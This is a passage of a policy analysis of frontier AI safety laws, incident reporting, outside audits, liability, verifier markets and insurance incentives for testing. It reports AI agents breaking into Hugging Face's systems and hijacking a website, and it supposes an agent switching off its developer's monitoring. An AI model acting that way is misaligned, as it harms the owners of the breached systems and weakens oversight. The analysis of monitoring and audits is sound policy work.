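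| Law | What the developer publishes or files | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report before each new or substantially modified model, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be injured | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework and reports at release | 72 hours | No audit, but a new state office oversees developers |
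| Illinois's frontier law | A safety framework, a report before release, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Set by the law | A yearly independent audit from January 2028 |
| Safety chapter of the EU's code of practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, both sent to the AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. A developer that doesn't sign has to show this another way.

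SB 53 relies on frameworks in which developers write their own promises. Each violation of a framework carries a fine of up to $1 million (CalMatters, 2025). Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law doesn't let the state block a release and requires no independent audit. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

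### Frameworks and reports since January 2026

Developers published new documents when California's SB 53 took effect. Anthropic, for example, released a Frontier Compliance Framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. But it already had a voluntary safety policy, and so did its main competitors. In a passage of the law reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), legislators found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, and complained only that their reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient.

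State bills that mirrored what the industry already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A study that counted frameworks before and after the law took effect in January 2026 would therefore credit the law for a practice developers had already adopted. The law's contribution was to make developers' existing promises enforceable.

The enforceability of these duties came into question within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's new AI safety law by releasing the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). *OpenAI disputes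 watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026) reports that the company said it was confident it had complied. The California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

If the allegation is true, OpenAI complied only on paper. If OpenAI read its framework correctly, the case instead shows that a developer can write a promise that is hard to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said the law requires developers, at a minimum, to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and communicate honestly about it. A regulator could reasonably ask each developer to state before a launch which safeguards apply at each risk level, so that disputes over what it promised don't begin afterwards.

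It is also hard to tell whether reports have become more punctual or informative. Before SB 53, some came out after the model was already in use. Google first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Developers must now publish the report before release, so a similar delay would probably break the law. But they may put the required information in the system cards they already publish, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes, so a researcher would have to compare the cards fact by fact to see what the law added.

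The public cannot see some filings. Large developers send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to the agency's page for its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only a yearly anonymized summary, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

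In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California has a milder form of New York's problem, because the public knows which developers must file but can't see whether they have. The state could fix much of this by publishing the date of each filing but not its contents, so that people could see if a report was missing without seeing any trade secrets.

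### Systematic comparisons

Only a few studies compare many developers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standard external audits. It also notes that the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk, as the aviation and nuclear industries do. Without such limits, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedure but may not be able to tell whether the resulting risk was too high.

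*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored how well developers document their models. Those that had signed the EU code scored only marginally higher than those that hadn't. Their advantage was mostly in practical information for customers, such as intended use and licensing. They did little better on training data, copyright, bias and energy use, which the EU rules mainly target. *MÖVE* therefore advises public buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation.

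This looks a good deal like paper compliance, but the study appeared in June 2026, about two months before the AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, so signatories had less reason to hurry. The study is also weak evidence about compliance with the code's safety chapter, because a developer that documents its energy use poorly might still test carefully for dangerous capabilities. Companies chose whether to sign, and if the more open ones were more likely to do so, even the signatories' small advantage may have nothing to do with the code.

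*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined references to the AI Act in the documentation of models and datasets on Hugging Face. It found tools that detect personal data or check whether a model's documentation is complete, which suggests that the Act has created some demand for help with compliance. Only two documents noted a possible violation, but that number can't be used to estimate how common violations are, since few people will disclose their own.

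### Incidents that fell outside the law

Developers disclosed far more incidents in 2026, but mostly ones that SB 53 didn't require them to report. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had no duty to tell California. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law covers a short list of incidents, such as deaths, injuries and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. Such behaviour counts only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI was running a test at the time.

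OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents within days. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month. The public learned a great deal from these disclosures that it had not learned through SB 53.

Developers' voluntary reports were also selective to an unknown degree. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident, which the company hadn't disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website. A developer that reports voluntarily can choose which incidents to reveal and when, so even a long list of published cases may still be incomplete.

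Officials have had to rely largely on other powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the breach. Fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Such demands can reveal facts, but they come after the damage, and each official asks different questions.

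OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its definition of a serious incident covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information, which would have included the Hugging Face breach. The definition would not obviously cover an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, though such an incident might be stronger evidence of the risk of losing control of a model.

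California may go further than OpenAI asked. In November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

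*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. This is a sensible purpose for an early law, but SB 53 served it poorly in July. One of the year's most informative incidents fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, and legislators learned about it because OpenAI chose to tell them. A law meant to gather evidence should have a low threshold for confidential reports, including reports of near misses, and a higher threshold for penalties. Otherwise developers have a reason to argue that each incident falls just below the reporting threshold.

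### What outsiders found when they looked

An outside investigator's findings depend heavily on what it is allowed to ask, as METR's investigations in 2026 show. In August, METR and Redwood Research published a report on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI let them study the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. The report therefore has much more detail on what the agents did than on why managers had not stopped them.

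On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

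A low risk estimate may remain true for the next model if good safeguards keep the risk low. But models will keep getting more capable, so an estimate that depends on their limited ability could stop being true within a few months, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the change.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even though Anthropic had disclosed far more than the law required. This is why longer public reports are a poor substitute for an outsider with access. A company can have good security reasons to withhold such examples, so the omissions don't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone.

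Two days later, METR reported on the examination of OpenAI's internal monitoring that it had done with Redwood Research. The examination had found gaps in coverage, which OpenAI has since narrowed by monitoring more of its training runs and evaluations. This is probably the best-documented case of a developer acting more safely after outside scrutiny. However, OpenAI was already tightening its controls after the July breach, so it might have widened its monitoring without METR.

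Both developers gave METR this access voluntarily, not because a law required an audit. Developers that volunteer also tend to be those that expect to do reasonably well or already face public pressure. The Illinois audits will be more informative about how developers respond to audit duties because they will include companies that wouldn't have volunteered.

### Releases withheld from Europe

Developers have kept some AI products out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to users there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the licence terms still denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models.

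These are real cases of avoidance, but they are weak evidence about safety assessment. Meta made the 2024 decision during a dispute with European regulators over its use of personal data for training. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, and the AI Office couldn't enforce them for another year. Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, which shows that it also objected to the new rules, but declining to sign a code is different from withholding a model because of a safety test.

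To find out whether safety duties drive products away, a regulator should ask developers which law caused each delay. Weakening a safety test won't bring a model to Europe if the developer is worried about privacy claims.

### Separating a law's effect from everything else

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the following months, models became much better at hacking, the US government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. Any of these events could explain a change in developers' behaviour during 2026.

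Even a simple count of disclosed incidents can mislead. Suppose developers have 10 serious incidents in one year and disclose five. The next year their models do far more work, and they have 100 incidents and disclose 40. Disclosures have risen eightfold, but the share of incidents disclosed has fallen from 50% to 40%. Someone who saw only the disclosures might wrongly credit a new law with making companies more open.

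Some comparisons can rule out at least part of the competing explanations.

| Comparison | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's launch dates in the EU and the United States | Whether European duties delay launches | A developer may delay the launch everywhere |
| Facts that a law requires and facts that it doesn't, from the same developer | Whether the law increases disclosure | The developer may move effort from one to the other |
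| Companies just above and just below a revenue threshold | Whether the heavier duties change conduct | Hardly any frontier developers are near $500 million |
| A developer's public report and an outsider's findings with full access | Paper compliance | It covers one moment and needs the developer's cooperation |
| Developers that auditors visit early and late | Whether audits make conduct safer | There are very few developers |

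Launch dates are the easiest to collect. Suppose a developer's frontier models used to reach Europe five days after the United States and now take 20. Its smaller models, which the code's safety chapter doesn't cover, have gone from five days to 12. The smaller models give a rough idea of how much other European rules would have delayed the frontier models anyway, so the estimated effect of the safety duties is

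(20 − 5) − (12 − 5) = 8 days

The estimate is reliable only if other rules affect large and small models equally. Privacy law might delay a new flagship model more than a small one, for example because regulators examine it more closely.

Comparing developers audited early with those audited late would provide the strongest evidence on conduct. Illinois could draw lots to decide which developers auditors visit in the first half of 2028 and which in the second, then have the same outsiders inspect all of them at midyear. But with six developers, there are only 20 ways to pick the first three, so the three audited companies could all do better than the other three by luck one time in 20. Repeating the inspection in later years would help. Measuring many separate practices at each company would also help, but a company's practices tend to improve or slip together, which limits how much the extra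 measures would add.

For now, comparisons between a public report and an outsider's findings are the most informative, because they don't require a large number of companies. Examples include METR's review of Anthropic and the comptroller's re-examination of 32 New York companies. Such comparisons can show whether the documents give an accurate picture, but they can't prove that a law caused a change.

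### Disclosure and release decisions

There is good evidence that developers now disclose more than they did in 2025. Some of the added disclosure, such as new compliance documents, results directly from SB 53, and much of it results from incidents that the law didn't cover. There is far weaker evidence that disclosure duties have changed release decisions.

The best-known changes to launches in 2026 resulted from government intervention (Fable 5 and GPT-5.6) and the concerns of OpenAI's own researchers (GPT-6.1 Astra), not from audit or disclosure duties. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day it published a "high" risk rating for the model.

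A disclosure duty could still affect launches in ways the public can't see. Managers who would have to publish a bad result may add a safeguard or wait a week, but they may also skip the test. SB 53 makes developers summarize the assessments they conduct, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. Wright and colleagues describe the same incentive among New York employers, who could avoid creating evidence against themselves by never commissioning an audit. Disclosure rules can reduce this incentive by listing the tests every developer must run. They should also set a minimum testing time, because developers have reportedly shortened tests to meet launch dates.

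To find out whether assessments affect launches, a regulator could have each developer file a short confidential plan before testing begins. The plan would state the intended launch date, the first group of customers and the test results that would change either. After the launch, officials could compare the plan with the test results and with what the developer did. If a developer had several worrying results over ten launches and never changed a plan, that would be strong evidence that it was complying only on paper, however thorough its published reports were.

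## Rewarding developers that submit to assessment

A developer that expects only delay and bad publicity from a test has good reason to keep the test short or skip it. Courts, insurers, customers and regulators can all make thorough testing more worthwhile. They need to offer less when the developer already has more to gain from finding a flaw.

### When waiting pays

A developer gains by waiting for a test if

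p × d × L > C

p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that the test finds it. L is the loss that the developer itself would bear after releasing a flawed model, and C is the cost of delay. The rule assumes that the developer can fix whatever the test finds.

In the earlier Anthropic example, a 30-day delay defers about $550 million in revenue and a 10-day delay about $185 million. If, for illustration, the model has a 5% chance of a flaw and the test has a 50% chance of detecting it, the test has a 2.5% chance of preventing the loss. Waiting 30 days then pays only if the loss would exceed about $22 billion, and waiting 10 days only if it would exceed about $7.4 billion. These thresholds depend heavily on the true probabilities, which nobody knows.

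| Chance of a serious flaw | Loss that justifies 30 days | Loss that justifies 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $22 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 1% | $110 billion | $37 billion |
| 0.5% | $220 billion | $74 billion |

The table keeps detection at 50% throughout, which flatters the 10-day test.

If the chance of a flaw is 0.5%, the potential loss would have to exceed all the cash and credit Anthropic had available in September 2026 to justify a 30-day wait. The threat of financial loss can therefore persuade a developer to look for fairly common flaws, but it works poorly for very rare ones, even disastrous ones.

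Counting in days of revenue makes the calculation easier for a developer of another size. The 30-day delay costs three days of revenue, so at the 5% and 50% figures the loss must exceed 120 days' revenue.

Each reward changes a different part of the rule. Liability raises L. An insurance discount, or a contract open only to assessed developers, adds to the left-hand side. Faster approval lowers C at later launches. A safe harbour removes part of L once the developer has passed the assessment, which makes it the easiest of these rewards to design badly.

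### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others that it could otherwise ignore. Suppose, as before, that a serious public failure would cost Anthropic a quarter's revenue, or $17 billion. A 2.5% chance of avoiding that is worth $425 million, which is less than the $550 million cost of waiting. If the company also expected to pay victims $5 billion after such a failure, waiting would roughly break even.

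How much American developers would have to pay in damages is still unsettled. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would give them a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Until the rules are clearer, managers can reasonably estimate that a court would make them pay little. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for auditing to spread.

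Liability can fail even when the law is clear. A company that loses data in an AI-assisted hack may never find out which model the attacker used, so it can't tell which developer to sue. The developer may be unable to pay, or may believe that its model is safe and ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Economists have modelled the last two problems.

### Combining liability with testing and approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) describes a single developer that chooses how novel an algorithm to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its harm to others is harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone at once or try it on a small group, which reveals the harm. In a second period, the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm to everyone.

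Let u be the algorithm's value and h the harm to each household, measured on the same scale. The developer suffers the same harm as one household, so it keeps selling unless h exceeds u. Society, made up of N households and the developer, would be better off without the algorithm once h exceeds u/(N + 1). With a million households, the developer keeps selling until h is about a million times the level at which the algorithm becomes a net loss to society.

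If a regulator only approves or rejects algorithms, the developer builds algorithms that are too novel, because it still ignores most of the harm from those that pass. Making the developer pay for all the harm solves this problem completely, provided that it can pay. If its payments can't exceed its revenue, the developer releases too many algorithms without testing them, because it ignores any harm above that limit.

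Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing combined with limited liability comes close to the best outcome. After the test, even a developer with limited means makes the right decision, since it gains nothing from selling an algorithm if damages would take all its revenue. The combination falls short of the best outcome because it also delays algorithms that society would want at once. The researchers consider this loss small because a test usually takes up little of a product's life. That assumption fits frontier AI poorly, since developers can replace a model within months.

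A later version of the work, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), favours approval instead. In this version, the developer may be more optimistic than society, and the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs. Under the rule above, a developer that puts the chance of a flaw at 1% instead of 5% won't wait 30 days unless it fears a loss of $110 billion. Liability can't correct this, because the developer responds to what it expects to pay. A tax set in advance could correct it if the regulator knew the developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

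In the 2026 version, the solution is for the regulator to limit the number of users during a test, then approve or block a wider release based on the results. This works even when the developer can't pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partner programme, as a real case of a developer restricting a release to learn about its risks.

Approval does better in this version partly because the algorithm already exists, so the developer can't respond by building something riskier. The model also uses society's view of the risk to score every outcome. If the regulator shared that view and it was too pessimistic, blocking a safe and useful product would count as a success.

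Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, also allow for learning after release. In their model, a firm pays for tests, and everyone sees the results and updates the probability that the product is good. The firm gives up if this probability falls too low and releases the product if it rises high enough. It may withdraw the product later if bad news accumulates. Without regulation, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

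The regulator's best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. Suppose a good product is worth $10 a day to society, of which the firm receives $4, while a bad one costs society $20 a day. A firm that receives 40% of the benefit will withdraw at the right time if it bears 40% of the loss, or $8 a day. If it had to bear the full $20, it would withdraw too readily and the public would lose some good products. But a firm with only 40% of society's stake also has too little reason to pay for tests, so it abandons some products too early and releases others too early. Liability alone therefore can't make the firm both test enough and withdraw at the right time.

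Henry and colleagues find that when the benefits to others are large, the regulator should control approval and withdrawal, set lenient standards and drop liability. When these benefits are small, it should keep liability as well, to discourage firms from testing poor products for too long in the hope of approval.

AI may well bring large benefits to people who never pay a developer, but the result supports dropping liability only if a regulator controls releases. The federal review window in the United States is voluntary, so ending liability there would remove a safeguard without giving a regulator that control.

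| Model | Recommended policy | Can the firm pay for the harm? | Other important assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 | Compulsory testing and liability | Only up to its revenue | The test reveals the harm perfectly and is short compared with the product's life |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 | Compulsory testing, then approval | It doesn't need to | Society's view of the risk is the right one; a release can be reversed |
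| Henry and colleagues | Approval and withdrawal, with liability if benefits to others are small | Yes, without limit | Test results are public; customers don't react to bad news; the regulator serves the public |

All three models include only one firm, so it never loses customers to a rival by delaying a release. The models therefore probably understate how much a frontier developer would resist a test. The 2026 result doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release.

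### Safe harbours and weak audits

American law already gives the makers of some approved products a kind of safe harbour. Henry and colleagues describe how the Supreme Court protected a medical device maker from certain lawsuits in 2008 because federal regulators had approved its product, but refused a drug maker similar protection a year later. The EU's sandboxes offer narrower protection, in the form of relief from fines.

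For an AI developer, much of the reward comes from the flaws that a test misses. If the test finds a flaw, the developer fixes it. If the test misses the flaw and the model later causes harm, the developer can point to its certificate. The test is then worth

p × d × L + p × (1 − d) × H

where H is the part of the loss that the safe harbour removes. The table assumes a 5% chance of a flaw and a loss of $10 billion, all of it damages that a court would award.

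| Protection for a developer that passes | Value of a test that finds half of flaws | Value of a test that finds one flaw in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $50 million |
| Half the damages | $375 million | $275 million |
| All the damages | $500 million | $500 million |

With full immunity, the developer doesn't care how good the test is, because it escapes the loss whether or not the test finds the flaw. If the better test takes 30 days and the worse one 10, the developer loses $50 million by choosing the better test and gains $315 million by choosing the worse one. The worse test leaves the public with a 4.5% chance of a flawed release instead of 2.5%.

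If the protection is halved, the developer still gains $90 million from the quick test and loses $175 million on the thorough one. A safe harbour therefore needs a minimum standard for the test.

The legal protection offered by California's SB 813 changed as the bill was redrafted. The first version gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Pillsbury's *California SB813 AI development certification* describes the protection as an affirmative defence to certain claims, which a developer would have to raise in court. A later draft presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

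The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 offers much less. An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court can therefore ask what the auditor examined and give a superficial audit little weight. This largely removes the reward for choosing a weak auditor, but it also makes the reward for a good audit small and hard to predict. Victims might also use the audit against a developer that ignored its warnings.

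A stronger reward could still be safe if it had conditions. A court could presume that an audited developer took reasonable care, but only for the risks the audit covered. A victim could overturn the presumption by showing that the developer misled the auditor or that a competent auditor would have found the flaw.

### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets as a way to decide which audits deserve a reward. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. Each company must hire one of these regulators, which compete for its business. For example, the government might set a limit on how often chatbots encourage children to harm themselves, while the private regulators develop the tests and update them as models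 change.

Most of the bills that American states have considered are a voluntary version of this idea, in which companies would choose whether to seek certification. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such bills, calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations in its *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that a company could seek certification for a single area of risk, such as children's safety. The voluntary approach is easier to pass into law, but the most careless developers can stay out.

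According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for choosing verifiers. Verifiers can charge developers the market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't stop a developer from dropping a strict verifier the next year, so it leaves the main problem with auditor independence unsolved.

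Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a developer defend itself in private lawsuits. Fathom (2026) reports that university researchers will evaluate the pilot and advise whether to make it permanent, and that Virginia has so far ordered only a study of the idea.

Critics object that verifiers will compete on leniency, because a developer that wants legal protection has an incentive to choose whichever verifier is quickest and asks the fewest questions. Supporters reply that the government can judge verifiers by outcomes and revoke the licences of those whose clients cause harm. A verifier that expected to lose its whole business would be more reluctant to approve a dangerous model.

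This reply is convincing for common harms. If a verifier's clients run chatbots that hold millions of conversations with children, the government can measure how often things go wrong and compare verifiers within weeks. Disasters are too rare for this. Suppose 2.5% of the models a strict verifier approves have a serious flaw, compared with 4.5% for a lenient verifier, and each approves 40 models. The strict verifier has a 64% chance of at least one failure and the lenient verifier has a 16% chance of none, so the government could easily close the wrong one.

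For rare harms, the government would do better to test the verifiers directly. It could give each one a model in which researchers had planted 40 hidden flaws. A verifier that finds half of them would catch about 20, and one that finds a tenth would catch about four, so the government could tell them apart without waiting for a disaster. The planted flaws would need to resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee.

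SB 813 only partly provides for supervision of this kind. When deciding whether to end a verifier's designation, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. The law doesn't specifically mention harm caused by models the verifier has assessed. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, but not on how their clients' models turned out.

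Revoking a verifier's licence also has to affect the developers it certified. If their certificates stay valid, developers have little reason to avoid a lax verifier. They would have a reason to choose carefully if their protection lapsed unless another verifier repeated the work within, say, 60 days. A state with only a few verifiers would still hesitate to revoke any of their licences.

Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the original bill's voluntary approach but warned against deciding too early who certifies that a company is acting in good faith. That warning is a reason to license verifiers for short terms rather than wait until the science is settled. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that a bipartisan federal draft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification. Agreement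 on the general idea could still leave disagreement about who pays the verifiers and who can close them down.

### Insurance priced on audit results

An insurer that covers harm from AI has its own money at stake, so it wants to know how risky each developer is. It can charge less to a developer that passes a good audit.

Insurance makes testing less attractive to developers unless the insurer offers a discount for it. Suppose a flaw would cost a developer $22 billion and a policy covers $10 billion of that for a fixed premium. The developer's own loss falls to $12 billion, so a test with a 2.5% chance of preventing the loss is worth $300 million to the developer instead of $550 million. The test also saves the insurer $250 million in expected claims. If the insurer passes all of this on as a discount, the developer's total gain returns to $550 million.

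This kind of discount usually only restores the incentive that insurance took away. It does more when the developer underestimates the risk, because the insurer uses its own estimate. A developer that puts the chance of a flaw at 1% would value the test at only $60 million for its own share of the loss, but it would still get the $250 million discount. An optimistic developer may also think the premium is too high and go uninsured, so the law or its customers would have to require insurance. Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) include compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than liability alone when a firm can't pay for all the harm.

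For frontier developers, insurance priced on audits is still mostly a forecast. Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects insurers to demand independent evaluations from AI developers and from businesses that rely heavily on their models. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes him as saying that "insurance moves fast". Donors to his institute, AVERI, include the AI Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if he is right. Guerreiro and colleagues note that some major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

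The insurers are understandably cautious because they have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders' customers on the same day.

An insurer cares only about claims it would have to pay. If a policy excludes biological weapons or stops at $10 billion, the insurer has little reason to pay for tests that would prevent losses it doesn't cover. It may instead ask for an audit of everyday errors, which produce most of the claims. A government could insure the largest losses itself, but it should charge developers according to their risk, because free cover would protect them from the consequences of skipping a test.

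### Purchasing that requires an audit

Customers can make an audit a condition of buying. The developer then compares the cost of waiting for the audit with the sales it would lose by refusing it.

Buyers who require audits could make testing worthwhile for a developer even if they account for a small share of its revenue. If a developer launches four models a year and each 30-day test defers three days of revenue, testing defers 12 days a year, or 3.3%. Buyers who account for more than 3.3% of its revenue could outweigh that cost, as long as they would refuse an unaudited model and the developer couldn't easily replace them. A government could reach this share sooner if hospitals, schools and large companies adopted the same requirement.

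One early example is a draft Ohio bill under which courts would presume in favour of developers that complete a verification process, unless the other side proves otherwise. At a hearing on the bill, a witness predicted that public schools and healthcare purchasers would be among the first to prefer suppliers with a verification mark, according to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings. Brundage expects large companies to ask for audits before they use AI in critical parts of their business. He may be right, but OpenAI's sales after the Hugging Face breach suggest that buyers won't do this consistently without a formal rule.

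If a purchasing rule covers only the product the customer buys, a developer could submit a restricted version for schools to a careful audit and release its strongest model to everyone else without an audit. A government that wants to influence general releases should buy only from developers that submit every frontier model for assessment, including those the government doesn't use.

Buyers may also waive the audit requirement. If the only unaudited model on the market is clearly the best, an agency will want an exception, and developers will learn that they can wait for one. Exceptions should expire after a few months, and a senior official should have to explain each one publicly. The rule also has to specify what the audit covers. Otherwise, a purchasing department may accept any certificate with a reassuring name.

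Awarding contracts for honest participation in an audit works better than awarding them for a perfect result. If a developer loses the sale whenever an auditor finds a flaw, it will look for an auditor that finds none. The buyer could instead accept a developer that reports a flaw, fixes it and lets the auditor check the repair.

### Faster approval for developers with a good record

A regulator can shorten later reviews for a developer that has cooperated fully and fixed the problems found. In the Anthropic example, cutting a review from 30 days to 10 would save about $365 million at each launch. This rewards the developer only if it would otherwise have to wait, so a regulator whose reviews are voluntary can't offer much by promising shorter ones.

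Outside evaluators already work faster on models similar to ones they have assessed before, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The faster assessment depends on that similarity, and a developer's good reputation cannot replace it.

Aviation shows how far a regulator can take this kind of trust. Henry and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers certify parts of their own aircraft, and extended the practice in 2005. An official audit in 2015 found that one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own planes. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 394 days after its first flight, and the US government grounded it after two fatal crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. A long record of safe aircraft did not guarantee that the next design would be safe. The crashes don't prove that delegation was the cause, since a slower review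 might have missed the same faults.

Past launches are even weaker evidence of safety in AI, because each model can do things its predecessor couldn't. There are also few of them, and a developer with a 5% chance of a serious flaw at every launch would still get through three launches without one 86% of the time. Regulators should therefore give more weight to whether a developer disclosed bad results, gave testers the access they needed and repaired faults quickly than to whether it has avoided disasters.

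A shorter review also finds less, especially when the dangerous behaviour is rare. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing one launch in four at random for the full 30-day review. The average deferral would then be about $275 million, half what it would be if every launch got the full review, and a developer couldn't count on a quick check for its riskiest model. The developer would return to full reviews after a serious incident or a large jump in dangerous capabilities.

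## Preventing rivals from gaining by skipping assessment

Even a generous reward for testing may not persuade a developer to wait if a rival can launch in the meantime. A rule that binds every developer removes most of this problem. Suppose one company plans to release a model on 1 March and another on 20 March. If both have to wait 30 days, they release on 31 March and 19 April. Both earn revenue a month later, but the models still come out in the same order, so customers have no new reason to switch.

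In the earlier Anthropic example, a 30-day wait defers about three days of revenue. If customers worth 1% of revenue also leave for a year, the developer loses another 3.65 days' worth. The wait can therefore cost a developer about 6.65 days of revenue if the rule binds only that developer, compared with about three if it binds everyone.

The order in which companies release their models can still change if one company does more of its testing during training, or if companies have to wait for testers. A rule that preserves the order also benefits whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

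### Two developers deciding whether to wait

Suppose two equal developers, A and B, each have a finished model and can either wait 30 days for a test or release immediately. Waiting defers three days of revenue. Assume the test is worth four days of revenue to the developer that takes it, because it may prevent an expensive failure. If only one developer waits, customers worth 3.65 days of revenue move to the other.

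The table gives A's result and then B's, in days of revenue. The reward is worth two days and the penalty four.

| Choices | No rule | Voluntary rule with a reward for waiting | Enforced rule with a penalty for not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | +1, +1 | +3, +3 | +1, +1 |
| A waits, B releases | −2.65, +3.65 | −0.65, +3.65 | −2.65, −0.35 |
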